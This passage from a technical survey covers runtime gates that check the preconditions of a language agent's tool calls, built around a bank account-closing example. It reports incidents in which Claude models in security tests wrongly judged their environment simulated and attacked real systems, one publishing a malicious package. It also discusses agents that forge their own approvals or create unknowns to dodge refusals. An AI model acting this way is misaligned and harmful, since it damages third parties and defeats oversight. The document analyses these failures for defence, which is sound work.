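| Gemma 2 27B, trained for the task | 2024 | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2026 | 27–42% |
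| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 93–98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 100% |

Where the table gives a range, the higher figure is for prompts that included a worked example from the same domain. Feedback explains little of the improvement, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 already got 93% to 98% of the problems right on their first attempt.

So the strongest models have almost closed the gap on this benchmark. But its English descriptions are already close to PDDL, unlike a policy manual. Rosa and colleagues also tried 60 problems that involved time or quantities. GPT-5.5's files passed every automatic check in 97% to 98% of these cases, but matched the reference file in only 7% to 13%. A file can differ from the reference and still be faithful to the text, so these figures don't measure how many were wrong. A bank couldn't even make this comparison, because it would have no reference file.

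A second language model could compare the file with the text. Rosa and colleagues used such a critic and reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with 13, about as many as expected by chance. The critic had rejected eight faithful files and approved three unfaithful ones. The critic in the main experiments was GPT-4.1-mini, and a stronger model would probably do better.

*PDDLCoder* (2026) comes closer to the bank's problem. Its benchmark withholds the predicates, preconditions and effects, so the model has to infer them from a general description. The resulting plans then run in a simulated environment, which can expose a mistake in a physical precondition but not a missing policy precondition.

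A model's general knowledge can also lead to wrong preconditions. Guan and colleagues point out that if the description of an action is very brief, a model fills in the preconditions from general knowledge. That is helpful for a microwave, but at a bank the model might add what banks usually require instead of what this bank's policy requires, and the invented condition would look like all the others. Requiring every condition to cite a paragraph of the manual would catch this.

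### Learning from execution

Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM-V*, do without documents. Their system starts with a task, the names of the available actions and the type of argument each one takes. It works out the preconditions and effects by trial and error:

1. From images of the surroundings, a language model writes the objects, initial state and goal in PDDL.
2. A language model proposes a sequence of actions.
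3. The system carries them out until one fails. It recognizes a failure when nothing changes or the game restarts.
4. A language model decides whether the problem file was at fault. If so, it corrects the file and the system returns to step 2. If not, it guesses which precondition was unmet, because the environment gives no explanation.
5. From the guesses and observations, a language model proposes preconditions and effects for every action, and the system updates its confidence in each.
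6. The system draws up a domain file, including each condition with a probability equal to its confidence. A classical planner then looks for a plan. If it finds none, or the plan fails in practice, the system returns to step 2.

A condition normally starts with a confidence of 1. In each later round, the system multiplies the confidence by 0.8, adds 0.2 if the model proposes the condition again, and subtracts 0.14 if the model proposes its opposite. If the model stops proposing a condition, as it might after a bad guess, the condition's confidence falls to 0.8, then to 0.64, and it appears in fewer and fewer domain files.

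Zhu and colleagues compared the learned conditions with the true ones using the F1 score, which reaches 100 only if no condition is missing or superfluous. PSALM-V scored 91 in the household simulator ALFRED, and 100 in two video games and on a real robot arm that stacked blocks. Its plans succeeded in 74% of the ALFRED tasks, compared with 37% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned directly. When Claude instead wrote the whole domain model in one go, the domain model scored 76 but none of the plans made with it worked, so a mostly correct domain model can evidently be useless for planning.

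This method depends on actions failing, but an action that breaks a policy precondition does not fail. At the bank, a program that learned this way would treat closing frozen accounts as allowed. It could learn the rule only if somebody told it afterwards that closing the account was wrong, and by then the account would be closed.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, learn from logs of past episodes, and their system produces something much closer to a gate. One of their test environments is ScienceWorld, a text-based game about science experiments. An agent that examines the test object before the thermometer can end the whole episode. MetaAct turns such failures into rules as follows:

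1. A language model reads logs of failed and successful episodes. It picks from six rule templates, such as "A must happen once before B" or "do not repeat an action that changed nothing", and fills in the details.
2. A fixed compiler turns the completed template into a *guard*, a small program that allows or blocks each action.
3. The system replays the guard over the logs. To be accepted, the guard must block at least one action in 30% or more of the failed episodes. It may block at most 15% of the useful actions in successful and partly successful episodes, and there is a stricter limit of 10% for the successful ones alone.
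4. If the guard fails this test, the language model receives examples of what it wrongly blocked or missed and tries again, for up to three rounds.

The successful episodes matter a great deal. An early trial used only failed episodes, and the resulting guard wrongly blocked actions in 61.4% of successful ones.

The share of episodes with a rule violation fell from 70% to 0% in ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% in WebShop, a simulated online store. The researchers counted violations with the same guard that blocked them, so the task scores, which rose by 10.1 and 8.0 points, are better evidence. Giving the agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-flash, the same rules as text in its prompt made almost no difference to how often it broke them, with violation rates of 70% and 39%.

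Learned rules can work as well as an expert's, at least in games. Agents scored higher with learned rules than with the researchers' hand-written ones in ScienceWorld (62.1 against 55.3) and in a crafting game (97.5 against 76.0), and slightly lower in WebShop (62.1 against 63.6).

MetaAct would suit an overseer because a completed template is much easier to read than arbitrary code, and anyone with the logs can check what a rule would have blocked before enforcing it. But the six templates mainly cover steps that waste time or come in the wrong order, and a failure that fits none of them cannot become a rule. MetaAct also defines failure as a low score, so an agent that breaks the bank's policy but gets a high score for finishing its task does not count as having failed.

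### Preconditions that the code ignores

Documentation seems a better source for policy preconditions than trial and error, but software does not always follow its documentation. Bellibatlu and colleagues examined 34 tools that are meant to change data, drawn from four benchmarks for language agents. In three of the benchmarks, a program called tools with arguments that violated their documented preconditions, using a fresh copy of the environment for each call. A correct tool should return an error and leave the data unchanged.

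One tool that failed this test, from the customer service benchmark tau2-bench, adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. Its documentation requires the line to be active. The code contains that check, but it is commented out, so it never runs. When the program called the tool on a suspended line, the tool added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80.

In this case, a language model translating the documentation would have written the right precondition, while a program learning from execution would have inferred that suspended lines can receive data. If a gate's author had left the precondition out because the tool was supposed to enforce it, the rule would have gone unenforced.

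The benchmark's scoring did not reveal the problem because none of its reference solutions adds data to an inactive line. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore built 1,120 action sequences that do. The benchmark gave all of them full marks, but failed them all once the researchers had repaired the tool.

The audit confirmed seven defective tools, and most of the other defects concern effects. A benchmark based on medical records returns a message that a change "executed successfully" although no record changes. Its developers described this simplification in their paper, but the agent is not told about it. The researchers covered all the data-changing tools in only one benchmark, AgentDojo, where at least five of the 25 did not do what their documentation described. Research benchmarks are deliberately simplified, so these figures do not estimate the defect rate in commercial software.

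Automatic tests of this kind also missed most of the defects that the researchers planted. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, one of the written conditions covered the defect, but no test call triggered it. On tau2-bench, the tests were inconclusive for 96 of 180 conditions. People reading the code had already found most of the defects the audit confirmed.

### What no list contains

All of these methods produce a finite list of conditions. In 1980 the computer scientist John McCarthy used the example of a rowboat to explain why such a list is never complete. Crossing a river by rowboat requires unbroken oars that fit the rowlocks and a boat that does not leak. However long the list gets, anyone can think of another requirement. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

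The bank's `close_account` has four preconditions, and others are easy to think of. A court may have frozen Ana's assets, a loan agreement may require A7 to stay open, or Ana may have died and somebody else may be using her password. The bank can add a precondition for each of these, but there will always be other cases.

The problem is milder for policy than for physics. A bank's written rules are finite, so a list of preconditions can in principle cover them all, and a compliance officer can compare it with the manual. But the list can't cover every situation where the bank wouldn't want the account closed. Policies often leave some of these situations to judgment, with words like "suspicious" or "reasonable", and whoever turns such a word into a predicate has to decide what it means.

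An unnecessary precondition blocks legitimate work, so a customer complains or an employee asks why the agent keeps failing. A missing precondition is harder to notice, because the action goes ahead and the log records it as an ordinary success.

*Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (Bachner and Gamliel, 2025), a small student project, illustrates both. In one task, a robot had to heat soup, but the students had removed the action that starts the microwave. Heating still required the microwave to be on, and no remaining action could turn it on. The planner could not find a plan and reported this, which made the fault obvious, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then identified the missing action. In the other task, the robot had to take a beer from the fridge and open it. The classical planners returned valid plans that left the fridge door open,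 with no warning, because nothing in the domain model or the goal required the robot to close it. The omission was noticed only because Claude's plan included closing the door.

Claude's suggestion shows that language models can help lengthen the list. Their training data describes many more ways for things to go wrong than one expert is likely to think of, and a person can review their suggestions before any of them becomes a rule. The resulting list is better but still finite.

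Developers also tend to measure the error that is easier to see. When MetaAct compares sets of rules, it weights each percentage point of wrongly blocked actions four times as heavily as each percentage point of failed episodes caught. Its measures of harm count only the useful actions that a rule blocks. This makes sense in a game, where a blocked move loses points. For a bank, closing one frozen account may be worse than delaying several legitimate requests.

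A set of rules probably becomes more permissive over time, because complaints lead people to remove conditions that are too strict, but nothing comparable pushes them to add missing ones. An overseer who reads only the refused calls will never find a missing precondition, because the evidence is among the calls that were allowed.

A bank can limit the damage by narrowing what the agent may do alone. For example, it could let the agent close only accounts with a single owner and no loan, and have an employee handle the rest. A simple account can still have a problem that nobody foresaw, but fewer accounts are exposed to that risk.

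### Whether people can validate the rules

To find a missing condition, somebody has to compare the rules with what the organization wants. Researchers often assume that people can do this when the rules are in formal logic, because such rules are compact and have an exact meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called rules in temporal logic interpretable, but none had tested this on anyone except their own authors.

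Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 people, some of them recruited from research groups in formal methods. The participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of rules for the blue player's movements. The rules were based on signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules about what must happen over a period of time. Participants had to decide whether every path that obeyed the rules would win, and could answer that the rules were valid, that no path could satisfy them, or that some permitted path would lose.

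Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time could have expected 50%. Participants tended to approve the rules, and were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the blue player to lose. For oversight, wrongly approving rules is the worse error, because rules that permit a loss are missing a constraint.

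Translating the formulas into English or presenting them as decision trees made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. People with more experience of formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who knew the field well were as confident when wrong as when right.

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether practice with examples would help. Their 55 participants chose between two answers, so guessing would give 50%. A control group just judged the rules. Before approving a set of rules, the other participants had to draw three winning paths on the grid that the rules permitted. Before rejecting a set, they had to draw one losing path that the rules permitted. For some of them, a program also checked that the paths obeyed the rules.

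| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% |
| Drew paths | 66% |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% |

The differences were not significant, and the overall average was 65%. The exercise may have helped so little partly because three winning paths do not rule out a losing one.

A list of preconditions is much easier to read than these rules. The rule sets in the second study contained 43 to 97 symbols and governed a whole path, including when things had to happen. The four conditions of `close_account` concern only the present state, and anyone can check them by looking up four facts. A compliance officer also knows the bank's policy well, whereas the study's participants had only just learned the game.

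The officer's judgment is similar to the participants', though. They had to ask whether a path could obey every rule and still lose, and the officer has to ask whether all four conditions could hold in a case where the bank should not close the account. Both must think of something the rules leave out, and shorter rules don't make that easier. The officer also has to watch for other tools that get around a condition, as `release_hold` does, which brings back some of the difficulty of reasoning about whole paths.

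Neither study tested lists of preconditions, so the percentages should not be applied to them directly. But the result for English translations is a warning for methods like that of Guan and colleagues, which rely on people to find errors in an English version of the rules. (Approving individual actions as they come up is a separate task with its own difficulties.)

### Testing rules on concrete cases

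People seem to be better at judging one case than at judging a rule. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study in which participants decided whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants did better than the ones in the grid game, but they also had training in logic and only two answers to choose from. Like the grid game participants, they had more trouble when the right answer was no.

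Software can use this by generating cases for people to judge. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that produces examples of behavior that a formula allows. Users often see from the examples that their formula allows behavior they didn't intend, and they revise it. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, found that the tool also helped them with their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations.

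The same approach would work for preconditions. A program could keep all four conditions of `close_account` true and vary the other facts in the domain model. Ten other true-or-false facts would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations in which the gate would allow the call. Nobody would review them all, but a compliance officer could look at ten cases with one unusual fact each, such as a second owner or a pending payment, and decide in each case whether the bank should close the account. If it should not, `close_account` is missing a precondition.

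A classical planner can look for loopholes that involve several actions. The tester describes a situation in which account A7 is on hold and makes `closed(A7)` the goal. If the planner finds a plan, as it would with `release_hold`, the rules have a loophole. If it searches every reachable state and finds no plan, no sequence of the agent's tool calls can close the account, provided the domain model is accurate.

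*VeriPlan* (2025), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, helps ordinary users turn their wishes for a plan into formal rules using templates, and lets them adjust how strictly each rule applies. It also runs a model checker, a program that tests the language model's plan against the rules. The researchers evaluated it with 12 people, too few to establish how reliably users notice that a rule is wrong or missing. Adjustable strictness suits someone planning their own day, but a bank should not let the person whose request is blocked relax the rule.

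A program that generates cases can vary only the facts that the domain model has predicates for, so if nobody thought of court orders, no generated case will contain one. Past cases can reveal some of these missing facts. The bank could replay its rules over several years of requests to close an account, as MetaAct does with its logs, and look for requests that the gate would have allowed but an employee refused. Each one reveals either a missing condition or an employee's mistake, and the employee's notes may mention a fact that the domain model has no predicate for.

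## How the checker knows whether a precondition holds

The gate tests `not on_hold(A7)` against its symbolic state, which is a description of the bank's affairs and can be wrong. If the state omits a hold on A7, the gate will let the agent close the frozen account, even if the set of rules is complete.

Planning researchers faced this problem with their first robots. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, distinguished the external world from the robot's internal model of it, and actions from the robot's descriptions of them. Munson argued that, because software cannot fully model the robot's surroundings, the robot has to monitor whether its plan is working.

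SIPE, a planner built at SRI International, could repair a plan during execution when something unexpected happened. But a person had to enter what had happened as predicates, which SIPE treated as correct. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) called producing these predicates automatically the "pixels to predicates" problem and considered it crucial for controlling a robot.

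A gate for a language agent also has to determine whether a fact is true. It can compute the fact from the modeled effects of past actions, read it from a *system of record* (a database or log that holds the authoritative value and that the agent cannot write to freely), or have a language model or a perception system judge it.

### Computing facts from past actions

In the account-closing example, the checker computed its facts forward from each action. After `transfer_all(Ana, A7, A9)`, it added `balance_zero(A7)` without looking at the account. This takes little computation and requires no access to the bank's database. It is also the only way to check a plan in advance, because the later states don't exist yet.

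The computed state differs from the real one whenever something happens that the domain model leaves out. Suppose a shop refunds $12 to A7 just after the transfer. The gate's state still contains `balance_zero(A7)`, so the gate allows the call to close the account with Ana's $12 in it.

The agent's own actions can cause drift as well. In the domain model, `verify_identity(c)` adds `identity_verified(c)` every time it runs, but a real identity check can fail, for instance because Ana's passport has expired. If the gate applies the modeled effect as soon as the tool returns, every customer who sends in a document counts as verified. The gate should at least check the tool's result first. Even that may not be enough, since one of the benchmarks that Bellibatlu and colleagues audited reports that medical records were changed successfully when they were not changed at all.

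When something unexpected happened, SIPE assumed that the last action had worked as expected and added an imaginary "Mother Nature" action to account for the difference. It also assumed that nothing was wrong beyond what the user had reported. If the user reported that block A was no longer on block B, SIPE deduced that B was clear, but did not check whether B was still in its place. Wilkins noted that such checks could take a lot of resources for a mobile robot. At a bank, a check requires only a database query, so a gate has much less reason to skip it.

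Some agents keep no separate state and rely on the model's context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) defines *state drift* as an agent acting on an outdated version of a fact although the update is in its context. On 50 test items, turning on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning mode did not help (84% correct without it and 76% with it, not a significant difference), but maintaining an explicit record of the state did. A program that keeps such a record will not overlook an update it has received, but the record can still be out of date if an update never reaches the program, as with the shop's refund.

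### Reading the system of record

The obvious remedy for drift is to look the fact up when the agent makes the call. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, whose system of record is the file system and the installed software. These agents often make calls that presuppose something false, such as the existence of a file. The researchers examined 120,801 calls from past runs of one coding agent, SWE-agent, and confirmed 9,595 with false presuppositions. More than 85% of those 9,595 involved files or Python packages, which a program can look up.

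Nobody writes preconditions for StateMirror's individual calls. It derives them from the call itself:

1. It converts the call into a standard form and adds the source code of any Python script that the call would run.
2. It extracts the facts that the call presupposes. If the code contains `from dvc import DVC`, for example, the package `dvc` must be available and must define `DVC`.
3. Read-only probes test each fact against the actual files and packages.
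4. If a probe finds that a fact is false, the agent receives a warning that names it.

Let φ(a) be the set of facts that action a presupposes, and ψ(p, s) the result of probing fact p in state s. StateMirror flags the action if the set

H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false}

is not empty. This differs from the classical test Pre(a) ⊆ s, in which a fact that is merely missing from the state makes the action fail. StateMirror flags an action only when it has confirmed that a fact is false.

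The researchers tested the checker on 2,508 human-labeled actions, of which 1,401 presupposed something false. They compared it with three language models that judged the same actions. In the table, precision is the share of flagged actions that were faulty, recall is the share of faulty actions that the checker flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median time per action |
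|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 17.7 seconds |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 | 14.5 seconds |
| Kimi K3 | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 | 16.8 seconds |

The language models saw only a condensed description of the code and could not look anything up, so the comparison mainly shows the value of being able to check. A model that could run the same probes might do much better. A high F1 score was also easier to reach than it seems. Because more than half of the actions were faulty, a rule that flagged every presupposition without checking any of them scored 0.728.

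A test in live use is more convincing. Across 385 programming tasks, StateMirror checked 3,829 actions and issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged actions then failed. When the researchers reran the affected tasks with blocking switched on, StateMirror blocked 46 faulty actions, and the agent's first replacement worked in 45 cases.

StateMirror missed 390 faulty actions in the labeled test, 288 because of errors in working out what the call presupposed and only 13 because of errors in the probes. This is encouraging for a bank, because `close_account` comes with a written list of conditions and the gate only has to look them up.

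StateMirror checks only physical preconditions. The calls it stops would mostly have produced an error anyway, so its main benefit is efficiency. On 79 affected tasks, blocking these calls cut the agent's running time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, while the number of solved tasks stayed at 48. A file system can show whether a file exists, but usually not whether the file's owner has given the agent permission to delete it, so somebody has to enter facts of that kind.

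It matters who enters the records that the checker reads. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents often record their own approvals. Suppose releasing a hold requires `release_approved(A7)`, and the agent fills in that field after reading an email that seems to come from the compliance department. The gate will look up the field correctly and find what the agent wrote. The paper therefore distinguishes such records from those that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) cannot alter or forge. At the bank, a compliance officer could enter approvals under a personal login, in a system that the agent can only read.

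### Between the check and the action

A fact can be true when the gate reads it and false by the time the tool runs. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. For example, the gate finds no hold on account A7, the compliance department places one a second later, and the agent's call closes the account a second after that.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel and office settings, each of which required at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on information read by an earlier call, without checking it again. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage such plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Combining the two calls into a single tool worked better, because the model no longer had to process the first result before making the second call. In one of the settings,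 this cut the average gap between the two operations from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

A hold can still arrive in the 0.07 seconds between the check and the write. Databases have long been able to close this gap completely with a *transaction*, which can make a check and a write behave as one indivisible step. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) describes MasuGate, a system that uses PostgreSQL transactions for this purpose.

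The harm from a stale fact also depends on what the call contains. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, sorts the outcomes of an agent's actions into three classes:

- *success*: the action has the intended effect
- *clean failure*: the action has no effect, and the agent learns this and can try again
- *silent failure*: the action takes effect in the wrong place, and nothing signals an error

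A coding agent can specify an edit by position ("replace lines 40 to 52") or by quoting the text it wants to replace. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and then altered the files slightly, as might happen if someone else edited them after the agent read them. When the text had moved by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without an error message. Edits that quoted the exact text succeeded only 17.6% of the time on altered files, but they never changed the wrong place, and those that failed did not corrupt the file.

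Looser matching applies more edits but risks misplacing some. On altered files, a lenient method applied 97.7% of single edits correctly and misplaced 2.3%. Althoubi's own method accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the next-best match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only about half of the single edits to altered files.

The call `close_account(Ana, A7)` identifies the account to close but doesn't include the facts that justified closing it. The gate could attach those facts to the call, such as a zero balance and no hold, and the database could reject the write if either had changed. If a hold were placed after the gate's check, the call would then fail and the account would stay open.

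A simpler method attaches only the version number of Ana's record, but it stops too many calls. If a clerk corrects her phone number in the meantime, the version number changes even though all four preconditions still hold. ATR, another system that *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* describes, avoids this by distinguishing changes that affect the decision from those that don't.

Approvals can also become stale. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests a design that checks authorization before the tool runs and again at the point of the write. In one test without these checks, all 14 writes went through, although eight lacked authority. With the checks, the system stopped three attempts only at the second check, including one whose approval somebody had withdrawn after the first.

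### Facts that a model has to judge

Some preconditions require judgment because the gate can't look them up in a database, such as whether the face in Ana's video matches her passport, or whether "please get rid of my old account" is a request to close A7. Robots depend on such judgments for almost everything. *SkillWrapper* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to judge predicates from camera images. On one robot arm, the model was right every time for four of the six predicates, but only 60% of the time for the other two. According to the paper, one wrong value can be enough to make planning fail.

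At the bank, it matters more which mistake the model makes. If it wrongly rejects Ana's video, she has to visit a branch. But if it accepts a thief's video as hers, the gate adds `identity_verified(Ana)` to its state, and nothing later distinguishes this fact from one that an employee confirmed in person.

Planning systems that use vision-language models typically commit to the model's single best guess, as *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) observes, and don't carry the uncertainty forward. A design from Bosch keeps it. Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, propose storing a source and a confidence with each fact. Their example is a robot that fastens screws:

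| Fact | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The screw has an M3 thread | vision-language model | 0.70 |
| The tool is a Phillips screwdriver | vision-language model | 0.82 |
| The hole has an M3 thread | design file | 1.00 |

The robot may tighten the screw only if the threads match, and the planner can exclude facts with low confidence. The proposal includes no experiments, and its example shows how easily the uncertainty gets lost. A query about whether the screw is compatible with the hole returns only "True", although the answer depends on a thread size with a confidence of 0.70. The confidence values also need testing. A confidence of 0.70 is informative only if about 70% of the facts the model assigns that figure are true, and the confidence of 1.00 depends on the hole having been drilled to the design.

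An auditor will probably find the source more useful than the number. If the bank discovers that its face-matching model was faulty throughout March, it can use the stored sources to find every account closure that relied on that model.

A gate can also limit how often it needs a model's judgment. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses a program to compare exact claims, such as the amount of a savings goal, with the stored value. Only claims that need interpretation go to a language model, which sees only the claim and the cited passage. Under this division, a program can check `balance_zero(A7)` without a model. The same division should apply to the arguments of a call, since an agent can invent an account number, and to any gate that relies on a guess about which phase a task has reached.

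### The simulation that was real

Keeping the judge separate from the agent also helps because an agent can be biased toward reading the facts in a way that lets it finish its task. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had to find text hidden on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told them in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

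In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic's first account of the events, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reports that the model reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. The model then concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

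That first account, from July, attributed the model's behavior mostly to the false information in the prompt. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was also biased. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs from the incident without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Making the evidence clearer in the original transcript did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

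Written as a precondition, the rule was that the attack was permitted only if `simulated(target)` was true. The model took this to be true from a sentence in a prompt, then defended it against contrary evidence. A program could have checked it before the exercise began by trying to reach an outside address.

A second model may not be a safe replacement for such a test. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior in tests.

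In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. A gate with a list of permitted addresses would have blocked the connection without anyone having to work out what the model believed.

### When there is no record

Sometimes the gate looks for a fact and finds nothing. The closed-world assumption then makes a positive precondition fail and a negative one pass, so a lost hold lets the agent close a frozen account. A third truth value, *unknown*, treats both conditions alike:

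| What the gate finds | Condition `identity_verified(Ana)` | Condition `not on_hold(A7)` |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is recorded as true | passes | fails |
| The fact is recorded as false | fails | passes |
| No record, under the closed-world assumption | fails | passes |
| No record, with a third value | unknown | unknown |

Rules meant to stop an action naturally take the form of negative preconditions (no hold, no open dispute, no court order), so the closed-world assumption is least reliable for them.

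SIPE already allowed a predicate to be true, false or unknown in 1984. An unknown predicate satisfied neither a precondition that required it to be true nor one that required it to be false. An action could also require that a predicate be unknown. The planner could then insert a step to find its value, followed by a separate branch for each result. Similarly, the bank's agent could query the compliance department's own system and continue only if it found no hold.

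When each condition can be true, false or unknown, the gate blocks a call if any condition is false and allows it if all are true. Otherwise, the verdict is unknown.

The gate still has to decide when a missing record means "false" and when it means "unknown". That depends on whether the source is complete. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, use the example of a software service that has passed its tests but has no entry for deployment approval. If the list of approvals is complete, the service has no approval. If the list has gaps, nobody can tell. Under the *local closed-world assumption*, someone declares which predicates have complete records, and the value of a fact follows mechanically:

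1. If the fact is recorded, or follows from recorded facts by the rules, it is true.
2. Otherwise, if the record explicitly denies it, it is false.
3. Otherwise, it is false if its predicate is on the list of complete ones, and unknown if not.

The bank could declare `owns` complete, because nobody can own an account there without an entry. It should declare `on_hold` complete only if every department must enter its holds in the same register. Even then, if the gate receives holds in a nightly batch, a missing entry at noon shows only that there was no hold the night before.

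Language models do not apply this convention reliably. ClosureBench presents each of its 320 scenarios under an open, a closed and a locally closed world. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, but it got all three versions right in only 77.4% of the scenarios where the answer depended on the convention. Its errors were mostly cautious. When asked to act on the answers, it requested more information in 22% of the cases where it should have refused because the missing fact counted as false.

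Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes, so at least some language models can do the task, and the study did not test the strongest ones. But a program can follow the three steps without error, so a gate does not need a model for them.

People have to verify that a record is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes how auditors do this by starting from independent sources and tracing each item into the books. The bank's auditors could sample the compliance department's hold letters and look for each hold in the register.

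A checker for shell commands in Althoubi's study rejected some valid commands because it treated an incomplete list of options as complete. In a set of 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones but wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Two of its checks, for correct syntax and for the existence of the program, rely on the shell itself. They caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. The remaining check rejects any command with an option missing from a list extracted from the program's help text. This check caused all 198 wrong rejections, in each case because the extraction had missed a real option.

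Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only when it fails one of the two exact checks, and warning when an option looks wrong. The invalid commands in this test were artificial, and a small trial with real output from a Claude model contained no invalid commands, so the results do not show how often agents make such mistakes.

There is no single right response to an unknown. When StateMirror cannot determine whether a fact holds, it lets the action pass and logs the uncertainty. That is reasonable for a coding agent, because a wrong guess usually produces an error message. Althoubi's method for edits refuses when the match is ambiguous, because nobody may notice a misplaced edit. An overlooked hold is like a misplaced edit in this respect, so an unknown hold should stop the call until a query or a person settles the matter. (The person also needs to see that the answer is unknown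 and not simply "no hold".)

The bank also has to prevent the agent from producing unknowns on purpose. The gate in *Bounded Loops* (2026) can return PASS, REJECT or INCAPACITY, but it may return INCAPACITY only if the request to the gate is malformed or a reference file is missing or unreadable. If the agent's own work is empty or malformed, the gate must return REJECT. Under this rule, an unreachable hold register makes `on_hold(A7)` unknown, while a blank field where the agent should have attached Ana's document counts as a failed condition. Without the rule, an agent could leave the field blank to turn a refusal into a question for a busy employee.

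## Blocking a single tool call

Once a bank has written its preconditions and decided where to look up each fact, the gate itself is a short program. It runs whenever the agent issues a tool call:

1. It intercepts the call. The agent's software sends the tool's name and arguments to the gate instead of running the tool.
2. It finds the action description for that tool. If there is none, it refuses the call.
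3. It binds the arguments, which means putting them in place of the letters in the description. For `close_account(Ana, A7)`, the condition `owns(c, a)` becomes `owns(Ana, A7)`.
4. It looks up each condition, which comes out as true, false or unknown.
5. If any condition is false, it refuses the call. If all are true, it allows the call. Otherwise it escalates, so the call waits until a further query or a person has settled the unknown condition.
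6. If the gate allows the call, the tool runs, ideally in the same database transaction as the lookups.
7. The gate reads the affected facts again and compares them with the action's add and delete lists. It records the values it finds, and raises an alarm if they differ from what the description predicts.

Suppose the agent begins by trying to close A7 immediately, and a shop's $12 refund reaches the account just after the transfer:

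| Call | What the gate finds before | Verdict | What it finds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `close_account(Ana, A7)` | Ana is not verified, and A7 has money in it | refuse | the tool did not run |
| `verify_identity(Ana)` | Ana's document is there | allow | the customer register lists Ana as verified |
| `transfer_all(Ana, A7, A9)` | the hold register does not respond, so `on_hold(A7)` is unknown | escalate | the tool did not run |
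| the same call, after an employee has confirmed that there is no hold | all five conditions hold | allow | A7 contains $12, so the gate raises an alarm |
| `close_account(Ana, A7)` | A7 has money in it | refuse | the tool did not run |
| `transfer_all(Ana, A7, A9)` | all five conditions hold | allow | A7 is empty |
| `close_account(Ana, A7)` | all four conditions hold | allow | A7 is closed |

This gate rereads the balance for every call, so it would have detected the $12 at the next `close_account` even without step 7. Step 7 matters more for facts that the gate stores itself and for tools that don't work as described. It runs too late to block the call that caused the discrepancy, but the gate can still block later calls that would have relied on the incorrect information.

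The gate should also bind the customer to the one in the login session, not to the name the agent wrote. Otherwise, if another customer, Ben, proved his identity this morning and has an empty account B2, `close_account(Ben, B2)` would meet all four conditions even though the agent is talking to Ana.

Software engineers have long used similar tests under the name *Design by Contract*, which Bertrand Meyer set out in the early 1990s. A function has preconditions and postconditions, and the program itself tests them as it runs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) adapts the idea to agents. It turns preconditions into requirements for evidence and authority, and moves enforcement to a control point outside the program. This separation matters for oversight because some agents can edit their own instructions and code, and could therefore edit any test placed there.

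### Three rule languages

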